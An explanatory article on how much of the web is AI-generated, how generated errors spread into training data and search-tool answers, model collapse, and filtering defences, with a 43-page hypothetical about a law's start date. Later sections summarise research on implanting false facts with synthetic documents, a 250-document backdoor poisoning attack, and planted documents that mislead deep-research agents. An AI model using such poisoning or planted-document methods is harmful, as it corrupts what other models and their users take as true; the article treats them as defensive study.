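Several teams have estimated how much of the web comes from models by running samples of pages through *detectors*, programs that look for wording typical of generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, covers 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated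 Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) samples English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a marketing company that helps clients get traffic from search engines, covers 55,400 English articles.

| Study | What it sampled | Date | Share generated or partly generated |
|---|---|---|---|
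| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | First half of 2025 | about 35% |
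| Graphite | New English articles, counted if mostly generated | Early 2026 | 50% |

Estimates of the generated share are higher for new pages than for the whole web because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Graphite's estimate for new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share for the whole web rose by 8.1 percentage points a year after January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year before then. Both can be true because a steady share of new articles still adds generated pages to the total.

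The 33% and the 10% are harder to reconcile, because both teams ran the same detector, Open Pangram, on English pages from the same archive. One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. If *s* is the share of generated pages that a detector catches and *f* is the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

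In one benchmark, the detector caught 72% of fully generated English texts. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from models. At these rates, if the detector flagged 27% of pages, the true share of generated pages would be 33%. The team's actual method combines two detectors and allows their error rates to differ between types of page.

The same correction would raise Pew's 10% only to about 13%, because its detector flagged around 1% of the oldest pages. The rest of the gap must come from other choices. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew used the whole text of each page, and the teams set different thresholds for counting a page as generated. Neither study measures how much each choice contributes, so the share of existing English pages with generated text could be a tenth or a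 third, depending on the definitions.

Detectors do best on text that comes straight from a known model. Graphite had three models write 2,000 articles each, and the three detectors it used missed less than 2% on average. Detectors miss much more on real websites. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested the commercial version of Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, and Pangram classified 31% as human. Some of those articles may really have been written by humans, which the researchers could not check.

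Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that Open Pangram and a commercial version agreed on 96% of pages, but most of these were pages that neither detector flagged. The published kappa of 0.61, a measure of agreement beyond chance, implies that they agreed on slightly less than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. Estimates for the whole web are therefore much more reliable than a verdict on any one page.

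Estimates of how much text is generated are least reliable outside English. Open Pangram caught only 36% of generated texts in a test of other languages. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17% of the non-English pages in their sample are generated, but more than half of those pages are in languages that none of the tests covered. The 17% figure is too high if the detector catches more of today's generated text than it did in the test.

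Government sites have much less generated text. Visokay and colleagues estimate 5.8% for pages on .gov addresses, which belong to US governments, compared with 29.5% for .com. Their method gives about 1.8% for .gov in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the 5.8% is probably detector error. Pew found about 1%. Across the web, generated text is most common on sites with few links from important sites, such as those of small businesses. Such sites account for nearly four fifths of the growth since 2021.

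None of this measures how much of the text is false. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false claims increase with the amount of generated text. They had a model extract up to five factual claims from each page and paid 50 people to check them. Months with more generated text did not have significantly more false claims (the correlation was −0.19). But with fewer than 36 monthly values, only a positive correlation above about 0.34 would have been significant, so the test could easily have missed a modest increase. It also covered claims of every kind, and the result may be different for pages about law.

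### From web pages into a corpus

Common Crawl is the largest free source of web pages for training. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* reports that Common Crawl makes up a significant portion of the training data for many models, including over 80% of GPT-3's, and that developers have often used it uncritically. A typical snapshot of the crawl has more than two billion pages, so nobody reads them before training.

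Crawlers collect a skewed sample of the web. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that carry misinformation. Similarly, the free Canadian archive of court decisions does not allow automated agents, but a generated summary of one of those decisions may appear on a site that does.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the spread of "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that resembles the name of a common laboratory technique, scanning electron microscopy. The phrase seems to have begun when software digitizing two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in another. Two Iranian papers used it in English in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.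 By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

The researchers gave models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely route. They could not confirm this, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its training data.

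The phrase seems to have been rare before 2020, so a model may be able to learn an error from only a few examples if nothing else in its training data contradicts it. The test's prompts also came from the papers that contained the phrase, which made it easy to reproduce. A model that completes an old paper with the phrase might not use it when someone asks how to photograph bacteria.

Snoswell and colleagues traced a scientific phrase, but neither they nor the teams that measured generated text on the web traced a false legal claim from one model to another.

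### Does training on generated text ruin models?

The best-known worry about generated training data is that it could lower the general quality of models. Researchers call this *model collapse*. It has other names, such as "Habsburg AI", which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) credits to the researcher Jathan Sadowski.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new data set. They trained the next model on that data set instead of the articles, and repeated this for nine generations. The last model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Rare material disappears first, because each model produces too little of it, leaving the next model fewer examples to learn from. Quality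 fell only slightly when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in the training data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that new text on the web does not replace old text. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, linear regression, replacing the data multiplies the original error by the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. When generated data is added to everything that came before, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error after *n* generations is at most the original multiplied by:

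1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum is about 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. In experiments with small language models, quality also got steadily worse with replacement and stayed roughly level with accumulation.

The web looks more like the second case, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that roughly three quarters of crawled pages still have no generated text. Dolezal and colleagues point out that it is still unknown whether collapse also occurs when many different models train on one another's output. Mixing is also less of a safeguard for recent facts. A corpus may hold decades of human writing about contract law, but everything about a statute passed in 2026 dates from a time when a third to a half of new English pages were written at least partly by models.

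### How many documents implant one false fact

A model can avoid collapse and still repeat a wrong date. Whether it gets a single fact right depends on how many training documents state the fact correctly, how many contradict them, and whether those repeat the same error.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) measured how many documents it takes to teach a model a false fact, by training existing models further on synthetic documents that treat the fact as true. The models typically began to answer as if it were true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Less plausible facts needed more documents. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents many times also worked well. For one implausible fact, the model went along with it 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but 50% of the time after the same amount of training on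 only 2,000. An error such as a wrong deadline in a real law is highly plausible.

A much smaller number comes from research on sabotage. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. But the planted documents taught a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. Ordinary text contains nothing about such a trigger, whereas it usually contains true claims that contradict a false legal one. The 250 may be a better estimate for facts that hardly anyone else writes about, such as the staff of a small agency.

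Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether consistent errors affect models differently from random ones. Small models learned from a corpus in which every mathematics problem appeared once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these proportions would give the right solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59%, but smaller models gave it no more than half. When all errors of one type followed the same false rule, models of every size gave the right solution between 43.5% and 48.8%, so they showed no preference for the truth. However, the models did favor the right solution over one false rule of a different design.

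These are tiny models doing school mathematics, so the percentages won't carry over to law, but the difference between random and consistent errors probably matters in law too. If a hundred pages each invent a different deadline, training won't make any one of them much more likely, but if they all repeat the deadline from before an amendment, training may do little to correct the error.

### A hypothetical with 43 pages

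Suppose a state sets the start date of an AI law and 43 web pages mention it. Three are official pages, and the other 40 are summaries written by models. Six of the summaries (15%) give a wrong date. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Hypothetical situation | Right date | Most common wrong date | Other wrong dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six wrong summaries all differ | 37 pages | 1 page | 5 pages |
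| The six wrong summaries agree | 37 | 6 | 0 |
| They agree, and sites copy one of them 30 times | 37 | 36 | 0 |
| The six agree, then the legislature changes the date and only the official pages follow | 3 | 34 | 6 |

A model that reproduced these frequencies exactly would give a wrong date 14% of the time in the first two rows, 49% in the third and 93% in the fourth. A model that always gave the most common date would be right in the first three rows and wrong in the fourth. Copying does more damage than the 15% error rate, and an amendment that nobody else notices does the most. Pages in the fourth row can be wrong without ever having contained a hallucination, since even the 34 summaries that were once correct are now out of date.

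Experiments on implanted facts suggest that 43 pages are probably too few to teach a large model any date firmly, so it would be more likely to guess, as models do with other rare facts. The risk that a model learns a generated error from training is greater for laws with thousands of summaries. For obscure laws, the greater danger is that a search tool finds one of the wrong pages.

### The faster route through live search

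A page can affect a search tool's answers within days, even if no new model is trained on it. To measure how often such tools rely on generated pages, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected the 26,266 different pages that the tools cited. They could read 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of those as generated. If Pangram missed generated pages at the same rate as it did on the 105 test articles, the true share would be about 23%.

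Generated pages made up 27.8% of Copilot's sources, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. The 25 most-cited sites, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, supplied only 2.9% of the generated pages. The rest came from roughly 1,700 other sites, most of which the tools rarely cited. A question about a famous law may therefore lead to good sources more often than one about a small state program, though the study did not include legal questions, and a generated page can be accurate.

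In the hypothetical, a search that returned five of the 43 pages at random would include at least one wrong page about 55% of the time in the first two situations, although only 14% of the pages are wrong. It would return no official page about two thirds of the time. A real search engine doesn't pick at random, and one that favored official pages would do much better.

A single misleading page can lead a language model to a false conclusion. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of a language model and research software that searches repeatedly and writes a report. Without planted documents, none of them reached the false conclusions the researchers had prepared. With one misleading document, they reached the false conclusion 54.7% of the time on average. The rate was 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five, so extra documents made little difference. The researchers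 designed the documents to mislead, so an ordinary careless summary is probably less persuasive.

Models give some weight to the source of a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about a fictional person, building or organization, and named a source for each table. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not answer from memory. They tended to favor government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. In the case of the 43 pages, a model that would trust one official page over one summary might still side with several summaries that agree.

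The researchers also used extra training to cut the bias toward repeated claims by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference for credible sources. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test forced them to choose between two answers. When they could decline to answer, most still usually chose one, even though they had no good way to tell which table was right.

### Keeping errors out

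Developers can defend against this by filtering generated pages out of the training corpus. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 English pages, of which 330 are generated, and uses a detector that catches 72% of those and wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages. The filter removes 238 generated pages and 30 human ones. Of the 732 pages left, 92 are generated, so the generated share falls from 33% to about 13%.

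Filtering out text that a detector flags as generated would help prevent model collapse, but it would do much less for accuracy, because the detector relies on style and drops true and false summaries alike. In the second situation in the table, the filter would leave about 11 of the 40 summaries, and one or two of those would be wrong. The share of pages with a wrong date would fall only from 14% to about 12%. The filter would also keep every false statement that a person wrote.

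Filters for known errors are more precise, but they work only after someone has found the error, and they also remove corrections. Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would delete their own article about it. Similarly, a filter for "Jared Cohen" would delete EFF's denial, along with pages about any real person of that name.

Giving official sources more weight works better for law. If a developer repeated each of the three official pages ten times, the share of wrong dates in the second situation would fall from 14% to about 9%. After an unnoticed amendment, this would not be enough, because pages with a wrong date would still outnumber the others by 40 to 30. Each official page would need to appear 14 times to outnumber them. A more direct solution for search tools is to retrieve the official text for the relevant date and ignore the summaries,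 as the best systems did in the tests on French and German law.

Weighting official pages more heavily also amplifies any mistakes they contain. South Africa's government published and later withdrew an AI policy with invented references, and a corpus that favored government documents would have favored that policy too.

*Provenance records*, which attach verifiable information about a text's origin, have the same limit. Dolezal and colleagues suggest them because they expect detection to become less reliable and think hidden watermarks in generated text are easy to get around, although several countries already have laws that rely on such methods. A record can establish that a person wrote a page or that a ministry published it, but the page may still be wrong. For legal information, recording which version of a law a summary describes would be more useful. Developers could then drop summaries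 of a law when it changes, whether people or models wrote them.
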